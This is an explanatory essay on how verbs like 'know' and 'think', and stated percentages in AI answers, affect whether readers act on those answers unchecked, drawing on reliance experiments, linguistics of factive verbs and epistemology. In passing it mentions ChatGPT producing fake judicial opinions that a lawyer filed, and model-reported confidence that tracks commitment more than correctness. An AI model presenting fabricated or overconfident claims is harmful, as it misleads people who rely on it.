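# How verbs such as "knows" and "thinks" in AI answers affect whether people act on them

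## The verb, the stated confidence and the decision to act

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language often express certainty or doubt, sometimes with verbs, as in "I know", "I think" or "I'd guess". Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists study how such wording affects readers, and in particular whether it changes how readily they act on an answer without checking it. Acting on an unchecked answer can do harm. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, cite the American lawyer who in 2023 filed a legal brief containing fake judicial opinions that ChatGPT had generated.

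Take a harmless question, the capital of Mauritania. An AI system could answer it in any of these forms:

- It's Nouakchott.
- I know it's Nouakchott.
- I think it's Nouakchott.
- I think it's Nouakchott, and I'm 80% confident.

All four answers name the same city, so the choice of verb doesn't change whether the answer is right. The wording helps a reader decide whether to act only to the extent that it matches how often the system is right. The reader also has to consider how serious a mistake would be. Someone filling in a crossword can use any of the four answers, but someone addressing a shipment of vaccines might want to look up the city even after "I know".

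"Know", "believe", "think", "suppose" and "guess" are epistemic verbs, which express a speaker's attitude to a claim. "Know" differs from the others because saying that someone knows something normally presupposes that it is true. These verbs are one kind of epistemic marker, a term for any wording that signals certainty or doubt, such as "probably" or "I'm sure". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, the source of the Nouakchott example, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) identified 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of uncertainty in answers collected in 2023 from nine language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots). They call an answer with no marker, such as "It's Nouakchott", a plain statement.

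Stated confidence is an explicit degree of certainty, usually a percentage. Researchers can get one by asking the model for it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a prompt that required a whole number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer was to be correct, with 70 meaning moderately confident. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its output, and it can be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, as the paper's title suggests.

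A comparison at matched confidence keeps the stated confidence the same and changes only the other words, for instance "I know it's Nouakchott, 80% confident" against "I think it's Nouakchott, 80% confident". Studies that use one phrase at a time cannot provide this. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) has a list of 18 expressions in which "think" and "am 80% confident" are separate entries, and each test sentence contains a single entry from the list. (That experiment tests how models interpret statements by users, so it offers no direct evidence on human readers anyway.)

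### Where the verbs occur

Readers can see verbs such as "knows" and "thinks" in the system's own answers ("I think it's Nouakchott"), in an interface or report that describes the system ("the assistant thinks it's Nouakchott"), or in what other people write about AI. The source affects how the wording can be changed. A designer can replace "the assistant knows" with "the assistant thinks" on a screen without changing the model, but the model itself generates a first-person "I think". The system's developers don't control the wording that newspapers use to describe it.

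In September 2026, the Associated Press started a public quarrel over how newspapers describe AI when it wrote in its Stylebook, a usage guide for journalists, that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected objections from people at AI companies. Dean Ball of OpenAI answered that AIs clearly do think and understand. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make confident metaphysical pronouncements. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, said that people routinely use mental language without meaning it literally. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, the Associated Press wanted reporters to describe instead what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

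Shevlin's remark is the most useful of these for studying behaviour. If people can use "the assistant thinks" without a view on whether assistants have thoughts, they can presumably also act on the phrase without one. Experimenters can therefore test whether the verb changes what readers do without first settling whether machines think.

### Reliance, calibration and trust

Reliance is acting on an AI system's claim without checking it, and overreliance is doing so when the claim is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also describes the opposite error, under-reliance, in which people reject correct advice. Wording that only makes people rely less can therefore reduce overreliance while increasing under-reliance.

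Experimenters measure reliance in several ways. Zhou and colleagues had participants choose between using the answer and looking it up later, which is close to the definition above. Others ask for an estimate before and after the advice and calculate how far it moved. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes this measure, called weight of advice. Kim and colleagues counted how often a participant's final answer agreed with the AI's. Agreement is a looser measure, because people may check first or arrive at the same answer on their own. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 58.4% of final answers matched the AI's among participants who never saw its answers, and 80.9% did among those who saw them without any hedge, so only the difference of 22.5 percentage points is evidence of the AI's influence.

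A system is calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches how often its claims are true. If it attaches 80% confidence to a thousand claims and about 800 of them are true, it is calibrated at that level. Verbs make calibration harder to assess because "I think" has no fixed percentage. Zhou and colleagues therefore first observed which phrases people relied on, then used those readings as the standard that a calibrated system should meet. Even good calibration does not determine how much people rely on an answer. In *REL-A.I.* (2024), a second paper by much the same team, people relied about 10% more on answers to questions involving calculation than on answers to other questions, although the expressions of confidence were the same.

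Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis give the common definition, that a person trusts a system when they expect it to help them reach a goal under uncertainty. They also point out that someone may have to rely on a system they distrust. Trust and reliance can therefore differ, as they did in Kim and colleagues' data.

In the experiment, 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Agreement with the AI in that group was 74.8%, significantly below the 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. The two groups rated the system's trustworthiness almost equally, at 3.86 with hedges and 3.90 without on a five-point scale,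 so those ratings alone would not have revealed the hedges' effect. The questionnaire also asked how willing people were to use the system, and that rating was lower in the group that saw hedges, at 2.91 against 3.25.

The results for trust and agreement may differ partly because participants rated their trust in the system as a whole once, at the end, while the experimenters recorded agreement for each answer. A reader may take "I'm not sure" both as a reason to doubt that answer and as a sign that the system is honest about its limits.

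People's reports of their own behaviour are not a safe substitute for observing it. Kim and colleagues' participants said they based 64% to 72% of their answers, depending on the group, on their own reading of the sources the AI had linked, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have misreported, and some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. Different measures of behaviour can also give different results. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment on ways of displaying an AI system's uncertainty. One display, which showed uncertainty for the individual relations in an answer, led people to report more reliance and to check less through links and web searches, but they agreed with the AI no more often. Whether that display increased reliance therefore depends on whether reliance is measured by checking or by agreement.

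### When a claim is worth acting on

The four answers about Nouakchott left open how sure a reader needs to be. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain *b* if the claim is true and a loss *c* if it is false, and that doing nothing brings neither. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. On average, acting then yields *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and it is better than doing nothing when

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0.

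Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, and so

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the lowest probability of truth at which acting on the claim is worth the risk. Doctors know it from Pauker and Kassirer's model of treatment decisions. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. This equals *H*/(*H* + *B*), the same formula as here. Both quantities are differences in outcome between acting and not acting, so *b* is large if ignoring a true warning would be a disaster, however unpleasant it is to heed the warning.

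With equal stakes the threshold is 0.5. The stakes were equal in the later rounds of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, where players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for looking it up. When the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9. If the 80% attached to the answer is accurate, acting on it at equal stakes yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the reader should act, but at nine to one it yields 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the reader should not. Medicine has both low and high thresholds. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill and treatment cannot wait, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

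Readers can often check a claim before acting on it. Pauker extended the medical model in 1980 to include testing, with one threshold below which a doctor does nothing and a higher one above which the doctor treats without testing; *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* gives a short account. The same reasoning applies to AI answers. Suppose checking takes time and effort worth *k* and always reveals the truth. A reader who checks will act only on true claims, and can expect *pb* − *k*. That is better than ignoring the claim when *p* is above *k*/*b*, and better than acting at once when *p* is below 1 − *k*/*c*. If the gain is 1 and *k* is 0.1, checking is the best choice at equal stakes for any probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If the loss is 9, the range extends to almost 0.99. An answer that is 80% likely to be true is worth checking in both cases. The threshold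 of 0.5 is right only for someone who cannot check, or for whom checking takes a lot of time or effort.

Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the ones the model prescribes, and that people often violate expected utility theory, on which the model rests. The formula is therefore better as a standard for decisions than as a description of them. It still matters for experiments on wording, because belief comes in degrees but the reader either acts or does not. A phrase that lowers someone's estimate from 0.85 to 0.75 will change the decision if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5 or 0.9. An experimenter who happened to choose stakes that put the threshold at 0.5 or 0.9 could miss a real effect on belief.

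### Two routes from the verb to the action

A verb could affect action by changing the reader's estimate of *p*, because an answer with "I know" may sound more likely to be right than one with "I think". Related wording has this effect. In research that UC Irvine (2025) describes, people were more confident in an AI answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in one that began "I am not sure".

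The verb could also change how high *p* must be before the reader acts. A reader might take "I know" as permission to go ahead, or feel that whoever claimed to know is now to blame for a mistake. In the formula, the second reaction lowers the *c* that the reader perceives. If the loss falls from nine times the gain to four times, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8, and a reader whose estimate has stayed at 0.85 now acts.

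Readers who take a stated confidence of "80%" at face value will put *p* at 0.8 after either verb, but others may round it up after "I know". So if readers act more often after "know" than after "think" at the same stated confidence, that alone does not prove that the verb has changed their standard. The experimenter also has to ask each reader how likely the claim is. If readers with the same estimate and the same stakes still act more often after "know", a change in estimate cannot be the whole explanation.

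The quantity to measure is the difference in the rate of acting between the two verbs at one stated confidence *s*:

*D*(*s*) = P(act | "knows", *s*) − P(act | "thinks", *s*).

The claim and the stakes must also stay the same. If, hypothetically, 70% of readers acted on "knows, 80% confident" and 60% on "thinks, 80% confident", *D* at 80% would be 10 percentage points. Whether the extra readers should act depends on the threshold. If the 80% is accurate and they can't check the claim, they are right to act when they would lose as much if it were false as they would gain if it were true, but wrong to act when they would lose nine times as much. When measured only on false claims, *D* is the verb's effect on overreliance.

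No published experiment appears to have measured *D* for AI answers with a percentage held constant. In the closest one, reported in Zhang, Lee and Carter's *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise* (2022), people identified shapes with the help of an AI assistant called ShapeBot. Participants guessed first, then saw the assistant's guess, and then made a final decision. Kim and colleagues report that the wording of ShapeBot's explanations varied between "ShapeBot thinks" and "ShapeBot knows", among other changes, and that the strength of the belief expressed affected reliance. Zhang and colleagues report the same direction in their own summary: people agreed with the recommendation more when the wording embraced it, and less when the wording distanced the assistant from it. Neither account mentions a percentage beside the verb. Without one, participants could infer from "knows" that the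 guess was more likely to be right, and that inference could explain the whole effect.

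## What "know" and "think" tell a listener, and why knowledge seems to permit action

The word "knows" gave people who read "ShapeBot knows" a reason to expect the guess to be right. Anyone who accepts that Sam knows it is raining also accepts that it is raining, but Sam may think it is raining when it isn't.

### Factive verbs and the negation test

"Know" is a factive verb, a term Kiparsky and Kiparsky introduced in *Fact* (1970). They sorted verbs and adjectives that take a clause by whether the speaker presupposes the clause, or takes it for granted instead of offering it as news. A speaker presupposes the rain in "I regret that it is raining" but not in "I suppose that it is raining." A verb isn't factive just because it firmly commits the speaker to the clause. Someone who says "It is true that John is ill" is committed to John's illness, but is asserting it rather than presupposing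 it.

Negation separates the two, because it overturns what a speaker asserts and leaves the presuppositions standing:

- Sam knows that it is raining.
- Sam doesn't know that it is raining.
- Does Sam know that it is raining?

Someone who says any of these sentences normally assumes that it is raining. If "think" replaces "know", none of them commits the speaker to the claim that it is raining. An on-screen message that reads "The assistant doesn't know that the disk is full" would therefore lead most users to believe that the disk is full, although the sentence is about the assistant's ignorance.

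The first person is different. Kiparsky and Kiparsky point out that "I don't realize that he has gone away" is anomalous, since the speaker denies being aware of something the sentence presupposes. "I don't know that this isn't our car" is not anomalous, because it can also be read as leaving open whether the car is theirs. An AI answer such as "I don't know that it's Nouakchott" would likewise not suggest that it is.

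Linguists have since disagreed about which verbs are factive. Some require only that the speaker presuppose the clause after the verb, while others also require that the clause follow from the sentence without exception. Some uses of "know" seem to fail the stricter standard. Degen and Tonhauser, in *Are there factive predicates?* (2022), cite the example that everyone "knew" that stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors proved that bacteria did. They tested 20 verbs and phrases. In one experiment, 266 participants imagined overhearing questions at a party, such as "Does Edward think that Julian dances salsa?", and used a slider to rate whether the person asking was certain that Julian dances salsa.

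"Know" ranked second from the top and "think" third from the bottom, but the scores between them had no gap that would split the verbs into two groups. "Acknowledge", "hear" and "inform", which linguists had classed as only sometimes factive, scored at least as high as "reveal" or "discover", which they had classed as factive. Another 436 people answered yes or no instead of moving a slider, and their answers put the verbs in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.983).

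Degen and Tonhauser concluded that their experiments gave little support to a sharp division between factive verbs and other verbs. The course notes *An important distinction* treat whether a single inference comes in degrees as a separate question. If a verb has one reading that presupposes its clause is true and another that doesn't, and people differ in which reading they choose, the average response will fall in the middle even though each person either drew the inference or didn't.

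The dispute makes little difference to the comparison between "know" and "think", because the two are far apart wherever linguists draw the line. It matters more to a designer who hopes to avoid the effect of "the assistant knows" by writing "the assistant sees" or "the assistant discovered". Those verbs also scored high, at 0.81 and 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A factive verb such as "know" doesn't give a claim any support that the speaker lacks. A colleague who says "Sam knows that it's raining" endorses Sam's belief as well as reporting it. When an AI system generates "I know it's Nouakchott", nobody else is endorsing the answer. An operator whose interface displays "the assistant knows it's Nouakchott" does endorse it, but the value of that endorsement depends on whether the operator has checked the answer.

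### "I think" as a way of softening a claim

If someone asks for the capital of Mauritania, the reply "I think it's Nouakchott" is, taken literally, about the speaker. In *Parenthetical Verbs* (1952), the philosopher J. O. Urmson observed that verbs like "think" can move around the sentence like a remark in brackets, so "It's Nouakchott, I think" serves the same purpose as "I think it's Nouakchott". In this use, the speaker is answering the question and indicating how far to trust the answer, rather than describing their own state of mind.

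Simons, in *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition* (2007), shows that a speaker can use "Henry thinks" either to suggest that something is true or to report what Henry thinks. "Henry thinks that she was with Bill" offers Bill as the answer when the question is "Who was Louise with last night?" A nearly identical sentence is about Henry's thought when the question is "What is bothering Henry?" Some linguists explain this by giving "think" a second meaning or a different place in the grammar, but Simons argues that ordinary reasoning about conversation is enough to explain it.

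She imagines a language in which "think" and "believe" can only describe beliefs. A hearer asks about Louise and is told that Henry thinks she was with Bill. Assuming that the reply is meant to be relevant, the hearer takes "Louise was with Bill" as the proposed answer. The speaker could have said this outright, so the hearer concludes that the speaker lacked the evidence to do so and is offering Henry's belief as the source. Since this softened reading arises even in a language that has no special verb for it, English doesn't need one either.

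On this account, listeners hear doubt in "I think it's Nouakchott" because the speaker could have said "It's Nouakchott" and didn't. They don't infer doubt when the speaker has another reason for adding "I think". In "I think you're standing on my foot", for example, the phrase is polite, so listeners don't take it as a sign of weak evidence.

The linguist Joan Hooper held that a speaker who uses "I think" in this way still asserts the clause after it. Simons disagrees, because asserting something commits the speaker to it completely, and people usually say "I think" to avoid that commitment. Her view fits the fact that people who turn out to be wrong can defend themselves with "I only said I thought so" but not with "I only said I knew it". So a reader who wants someone to blame if an answer is wrong has a reason to treat "know" and "think" differently, even if the answer seems equally likely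 to be right with either verb.

### From "thinks" to "doesn't know", and from there to "it's false"

Linguists also compare "think" and "believe" directly with "know". Rouillard and Schwarz treat "know" as stronger than "believe" because it adds the presupposition that the claim is true. Hearers expect a speaker to choose the stronger verb when its presupposition holds. Among people who all accept that Tesla designed the Tesla coil, the sentence "Kim believes that Tesla designed the Tesla coil" is odd because it seems to suggest that Tesla didn't design it.

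Suppose an engineer writes in a report that "the assistant thinks it's Nouakchott". A reader could reason as follows:

1. The engineer wrote "thinks" and could have written "knows".
2. "Knows" would have suited an engineer who took the answer to be correct and the assistant to have good grounds for it.
3. So the engineer either isn't sure of the answer or doubts the assistant's grounds.
4. The engineer has surely looked up the capital of Mauritania, so "isn't sure" is unlikely. If the grounds aren't the problem, the engineer must believe that the answer is wrong.

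The fourth and last step is the stronger proposal that "thinks" hints at falsehood. *An Epistemic Step for Anti-Presuppositions* (Chemla, 2008) sets out the assumptions this step needs, chiefly that the speaker has an opinion on the matter. A reader who believes the engineer is as ignorant as everyone else has to stop at step 3. Step 4 is never available in the first person, because a speaker who says "I think it's Nouakchott" claims to believe it and can't also be hinting that it's somewhere else. An AI system's own "I think" therefore supports at most the conclusion that the system doesn't know, whereas "the assistant thinks" in somebody else's report can suggest that the assistant is mistaken.

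Even the weaker conclusion isn't part of the verb's meaning, since a speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "I think it's Nouakchott. In fact, I know it is." Some languages have a verb that conveys the hint more strongly. A Mandarin speaker who uses *yǐwéi* to report Mum's belief that they are ill conveys roughly that Mum is under the impression that they are ill.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental evidence on English. In its 192 short passages, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first is either present or absent. Each passage stopped just before naming a place, after either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Each of 613 people completed one passage. For 41 language models, the paper compares the probabilities each model gave to the old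 place and the new one.

People named the object's old location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for". The models showed the same effect on average, and the human effect fell at the 49th percentile of theirs. The effect was stronger in larger models, though a few smaller or weaker effects went in the opposite direction. Whether the character had watched the move affected people's answers much more than any model's, and it reliably affected the answers of only 14 of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues suggest that the link between "thinks" and false belief could be learned from text alone, if writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or untrue claims.

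This supports the stronger proposal only indirectly. The experiment compared "thinks" with "looks for", which may bring the object's real location to mind because a successful search ends there. The effect could therefore come partly from "looks for" drawing answers towards that location, rather than from "thinks". The experiment also concerned a character in a story, so it provides little evidence about "I think".

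*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a computational model of how people judge sentences with these verbs. Participants watched an animated player search boxes for keys and rated statements about the player's beliefs. In the model, "the player believes that *p*" is true when the player gives *p* a probability of at least 0.75, a threshold that the researchers fitted to the ratings. The threshold is 0.95 for "certain" and 0.20 for "might". "Knows that *p*" means that the player believes *p* and that *p* is true, with no threshold of its own. "Doesn't know that *p*" means that *p* is true but the player doesn't believe it, as the negation test would lead one to expect. The model's judgments correlated highly with people's.

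On this definition, a player who is 80% confident of an answer knows it if it is true and only believes it if it is false. Likewise, if a screen reads "the assistant knows it's Nouakchott (80% confident)", the percentage is the assistant's confidence, and "knows" adds the screen writer's claim that the answer is right. A reader who trusts that writer should put the probability well above 80%, and so has a good reason to act more readily than if the screen said "thinks" with the same percentage. If the verb comes from the same system as the percentage, it adds no independent confirmation, and the reader has no such reason.

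### Children who choose between speakers

Developmental psychologists have tested whether children respond differently to "know" and "think" when they have to act on what a speaker says. Moore, Bryant and Furrow studied children aged three to eight in *Mental Terms and the Development of Certainty* (1989). *Children's ability to use speaker certainty in learning novel words* (2013) describes this kind of task, in which a sweet is in either a red or a blue box. One puppet tells the child "I think the sweet is in the blue box" and another says "I know the sweet is in the red box".

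In the 1989 study, three-year-olds picked a box at random. Four-year-olds followed "know" over "think" more often than chance, though not always. Children didn't reliably rank "think" above "guess" until they were eight, which suggests that they distinguish "know" from the other verbs well before they can rank the rest.

A child can follow the puppet that "knows" without understanding factivity, because the child only needs to hear that one puppet is surer. In the 2013 study, 52 Dutch children aged four and five heard two puppets apply the same invented word to different objects. One said "I know this is a mit" and the other said "I think this is a mit", and the children tended to choose the surer puppet's object. When the puppets used neither verb, the children still tended to follow the one that said it played with the object a lot over the one that had never played with it.

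The finding that children distinguish the verbs at about age four may also partly reflect how they were tested. In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Know and Think*, Dudley, Orita and colleagues argue that earlier tasks often didn't suit preschoolers, and they designed an interactive task to test factivity itself. Some three-year-olds could tell the verbs apart in that task, according to the University of Maryland (2014).

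Adults share the preference for whoever claims to know, but they can give it up. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) describes an experiment by Tenney and colleagues with two eyewitnesses to a broken window. Each witness "knew" who had hit the ball, but they named different people. One also "knew" that the ball was red, while the other said "I think maybe the ball was blue". Adults and children of five and six at first tended to believe the witness who had been sure of everything. Then the experimenters revealed that the ball was white, so both witnesses had been wrong about it. Adults now favoured the witness who had hedged, while the children still favoured the one who had been sure. Adults whose attention was taxed chose as the children did, so a hurried reader of AI answers might also keep trusting "I know"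 after it has proved wrong.

Birch and colleagues' three experiments covered 662 children aged three to twelve. In the first, two women said what was in a series of closed boxes, one confidently ("I know it's a rabbit") and the other hesitantly ("maybe a puppy?"). Some children saw both women look inside first, which justified the confidence, while for the others neither woman had looked, which justified the hesitation. Across the experiments, children from about four preferred a confident speaker with grounds for confidence to a confident speaker without them. Even at seven or eight, they gave no credit to a speaker whose hesitation was justified. The women's gestures and tone of voice changed along with their words, so the results concern expressed confidence in general, not the verb alone.

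### The step from knowing to acting

A child who opens the red box believes the puppet and acts on what it said. Philosophers have proposed a principle that would make acting the right response to knowledge. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue that when the best option depends on whether some claim *p* is true, it is appropriate to treat *p* as a reason for acting if and only if you know *p*.

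One of their examples is about two people looking for a restaurant. Hannah follows a hunch down a street that turns out to be the wrong one, and Sarah can naturally complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know that the restaurant was there. This supports the "only if" half of the principle. The "if" half, that knowledge is enough, matters more for a reader who sees "I know". Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended it in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002) and in later work. Applied to the vaccine shipment, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

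1. You know that the capital is Nouakchott.
2. You know that if the capital is Nouakchott, the best thing to do is to send the vaccines there.
3. So you know that sending them there is the best thing to do.
4. If you know that something is the best thing to do, it is rational to do it.
5. So it is rational to send them there.

Step 3 assumes that people know whatever they correctly deduce from things they know. Someone might object that small risks add up, since two independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true are only about 90% likely to both be true. Step 4 is harder to dispute, because "I know this is the best thing to do, but it wouldn't be rational to do it" sounds confused.

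Jessica Brown challenged the conclusion in 2008 with the case of a surgeon who examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. In the operating theatre that afternoon, she stops to read the patient's notes. A student asks a nurse, "Doesn't she even know which kidney it is?" The nurse replies that of course she knows, but imagine if she took out the wrong one. The nurse seems right that the surgeon knows and that she should check before she cuts.

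Cases like this are bound to arise because of the action threshold. Suppose that someone can know a claim that has a 99% probability of being true. If the gain from acting rightly is 1 and the loss from acting wrongly is 999, the threshold is 0.999, and acting yields 0.99 − 9.99 = −9 on average, so the person shouldn't act despite knowing the claim. A higher probability doesn't remove the problem, because for any probability below 1, some stakes will put the threshold above it. Three claims are therefore in conflict: that people can know things despite some chance of error, that whether they know doesn't depend on the stakes, and that knowing something always permits acting on it.

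Fantl, McGrath and Stanley deny that knowledge is independent of stakes. On their view, the surgeon may have known which kidney it was while chatting in the corridor, but with the scalpel in her hand she no longer knows, and she will know again only once she has read the notes. This saves the principle, but it implies that the nurse is mistaken and that a person can lose knowledge without forgetting or learning anything. Contextualists instead hold that the standard for using "know" rises and falls with the concerns of the people talking, so the nurse speaks truly by an everyday standard, and a lawyer discussing the same operation could truly deny that the surgeon knew.

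Timothy Williamson had already suggested in 2005 that people can know something without knowing that they know it, and that high stakes may call for this further knowledge. If so, the surgeon could know which kidney it is and still be open to criticism for going ahead, because she might not know that she knows. But accepting this means accepting much of Brown's point, since knowing which kidney it is was supposed to be enough for her to act.

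A defender could instead say that the surgeon has to check because hospitals require it of every surgeon, whatever they know. Baron Reed's example in *A Defense of Stable Invariantism* (2010) has no such rule. You win a jelly bean for each correct answer about Roman history and get an extremely painful electric shock for each wrong one, and you may stay silent. If you are asked when Julius Caesar was born and you know, without being absolutely certain, that it was in 100 BC, answering still looks foolish.

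In Brown's case and in Reed's, what to do depends on the probability and the stakes, not on whether anyone knows. The principle may still describe what people think "know" permits, even if it fails as a rule for making decisions.

In *Descartes's Schism, Locke's Reunification* (2017), John Turri and Wesley Buckwalter had people read short stories and judge both what a character knew and how the character should act. The two judgments were closely connected, while the stakes had little direct effect on whether people said that the character knew. In *Actionability Judgments Cause Knowledge Judgments* (2016), Turri, Buckwalter and David Rose used statistical causal modelling in two experiments to test which judgment causes the other. The results favoured the view that people first judge that the character should act on a claim, and for that reason say that the character knows it.

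Turri's participants knew the character's evidence and had to decide whether "knows" fitted, whereas someone who reads "I know it's Nouakchott" in an AI answer gets the verb first and often sees no evidence. The close connection between knowledge and action makes it plausible that this reader would infer from "know" that the answer is safe to act on, but the experiments didn't test that inference.

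### Why "I know it, but I might be wrong" sounds odd

"I think it's Nouakchott, but I might be wrong" sounds ordinary, but replacing "think" with "know" makes the speaker seem to take the claim back halfway through. If saying "I know" invites the listener to act, that would explain the oddity, because adding "but I might be wrong" withdraws the invitation. Philosophers have offered more specific explanations.

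David Lewis argued in *Elusive Knowledge* (1996) that knowing something means having evidence that eliminates every possibility of error except those one may properly ignore. Mentioning a possibility makes it hard to ignore, so in "I know it's Nouakchott, but I might be wrong", the second half undermines the first. Stanley proposed in 2005 that "I might be wrong" means roughly that nothing the speaker knows obviously rules out a mistake. The sentence is then a contradiction, because a speaker who knows that it's Nouakchott knows something that rules out any other answer. His explanation allows for knowledge based on imperfect evidence. Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew (2009) think that the sentence can be true, and that it sounds wrong because nobody would mention a chance of error without a real reason for doubt.

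It is easier to say that someone else knows something but doubts it than to say this about oneself. In 1966, Colin Radford described a man who believes he is guessing the answers to a history quiz but gets many right, because he once learned the dates and has forgotten learning them. Many people are willing to say that he knows the answers, though he could hardly say so himself.

This complicates the comparison at matched confidence. "I know it's Nouakchott, and I'm 80% confident" implies a 20% chance of error and sounds odd in the same way, while "I think it's Nouakchott, and I'm 80% confident" sounds natural. A reader might round the number up, take "know" loosely, or lose confidence in the system because of its strange wording. The last reaction would make people act less often after "know". An experimenter who compares the two sentences should therefore ask participants how natural each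 one sounds, because a small difference in behaviour could hide two larger effects that cancel out.

### Whether a language model can know anything

Some philosophers deny that "knows" can be literally true of a language model. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking which country is south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob replies "I think it's Burundi", and a chatbot called BOT replies "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda". Alice could reasonably say that both of them knew, but Shanahan argues that "knew" means something different for Bob than for BOT.

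Shanahan's argument starts with the bare model, the trained network without the software around it. It only works out which words are likely to come next. Having beliefs, in the full sense, requires being able to tell truth from falsehood, which requires something outside the text to check a claim against. Bob can look at a map or ask someone, but the bare model can't do either, so Shanahan concludes that it has no beliefs and doesn't really know anything. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" means knowing a fact about words, not knowing where Burundi is. He makes the same point with a nursery rhyme, in which "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" but there is no fact about the world to know.

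Shanahan accepts that a model can contain knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. He also doesn't object to saying that a phone "thinks we're in the car park", as long as everyone understands it as shorthand. He leaves open whether a whole system built on a language model could have beliefs. The question at least makes sense for such a system, he writes, and talk of belief becomes more compelling if the system consults outside sources and corrects itself in light of them. Many assistants now search the web and run code before they answer, so this point matters more than it did in 2022.

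In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that a model trained to predict text could still have beliefs. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that keep track of what is true, because doing so is useful. Training a model to predict text might have a similar result, and experiments can test whether it has. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that simple true and false statements produce separable patterns of activity inside language models, and that altering those patterns can make a model treat a false statement as true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier methods for reading beliefs out of a model failed even on simple negations of the sentences used to develop them.

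Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that chatbots answer questions, that answering questions the way they do is a sign of knowing things, and that whatever knows things has beliefs. They regard "it only predicts the next word" as a fallacy, since a low-level description of a system doesn't exclude a higher-level one. Shanahan's side can reply that a chatbot "answers" only in the sense in which a phone "thinks". The two sides then disagree about whether the everyday description of what chatbots do is literal, and neither can settle that by pointing to the behaviour, because they already agree on it.

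The dispute is about the belief that "knows" attributes to the system. Someone with vaccines to ship needs the claim to be true, and people act on encyclopedias without supposing that the books believe anything. But the verb could mislead that person in practice, because when Bob knows something, he can also look things up, notice a conflict and change his mind. A reader who infers from "I know it's Nouakchott" that the system has done any of this may be wrong even when the city is right.

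## How often people rely on each phrase in an AI answer

In autumn 2023, Zhou and colleagues had 25 people in the United States repeatedly decide whether to use AI answers that opened with phrases such as "I know it's" or "I think it's". Their paper lists how often people relied on each of about a hundred phrases, which allows a direct comparison of the verbs.

Participants imagined playing a trivia game with help from an AI agent called Marvin. Every question asked for a country's capital. The researchers used the countries that players of the quiz site Sporcle find hardest, so that few participants would know the answer. Participants saw only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the name of the city. They could rely on Marvin or say that they would look the answer up later. Each participant made 106 of these choices. In this version of the game, they scored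 no points and never found out whether Marvin was right.

The openings were phrases that language models of the time often produced. The researchers left out phrases that consisted mainly of a number, such as "Confidence: 90%", because they would have looked out of place among the others.

| Opening of the answer | Participants who relied on it | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know it's | 25 of 25 | 100% | 87–100% |
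| I'm sure it's | 22 of 25 | 88% | 70–96% |
| I believe it's | 16 of 25 | 64% | 45–80% |
| I think it's | 11 of 25 | 44% | 27–63% |
| I'm guessing it's | 2 of 25 | 8% | 2–25% |
| Plain statements, such as "The answer is" | (average) | 86% | – |

Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 4%, which is what we would expect if each of the 25 participants saw each phrase once. The counts in the table assume that they did. Zhou and colleagues give no intervals for single phrases, so the intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula for a proportion. They show how far the rate in a larger population could plausibly be from the rate in such a small sample.

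### Which gaps a sample of 25 can support

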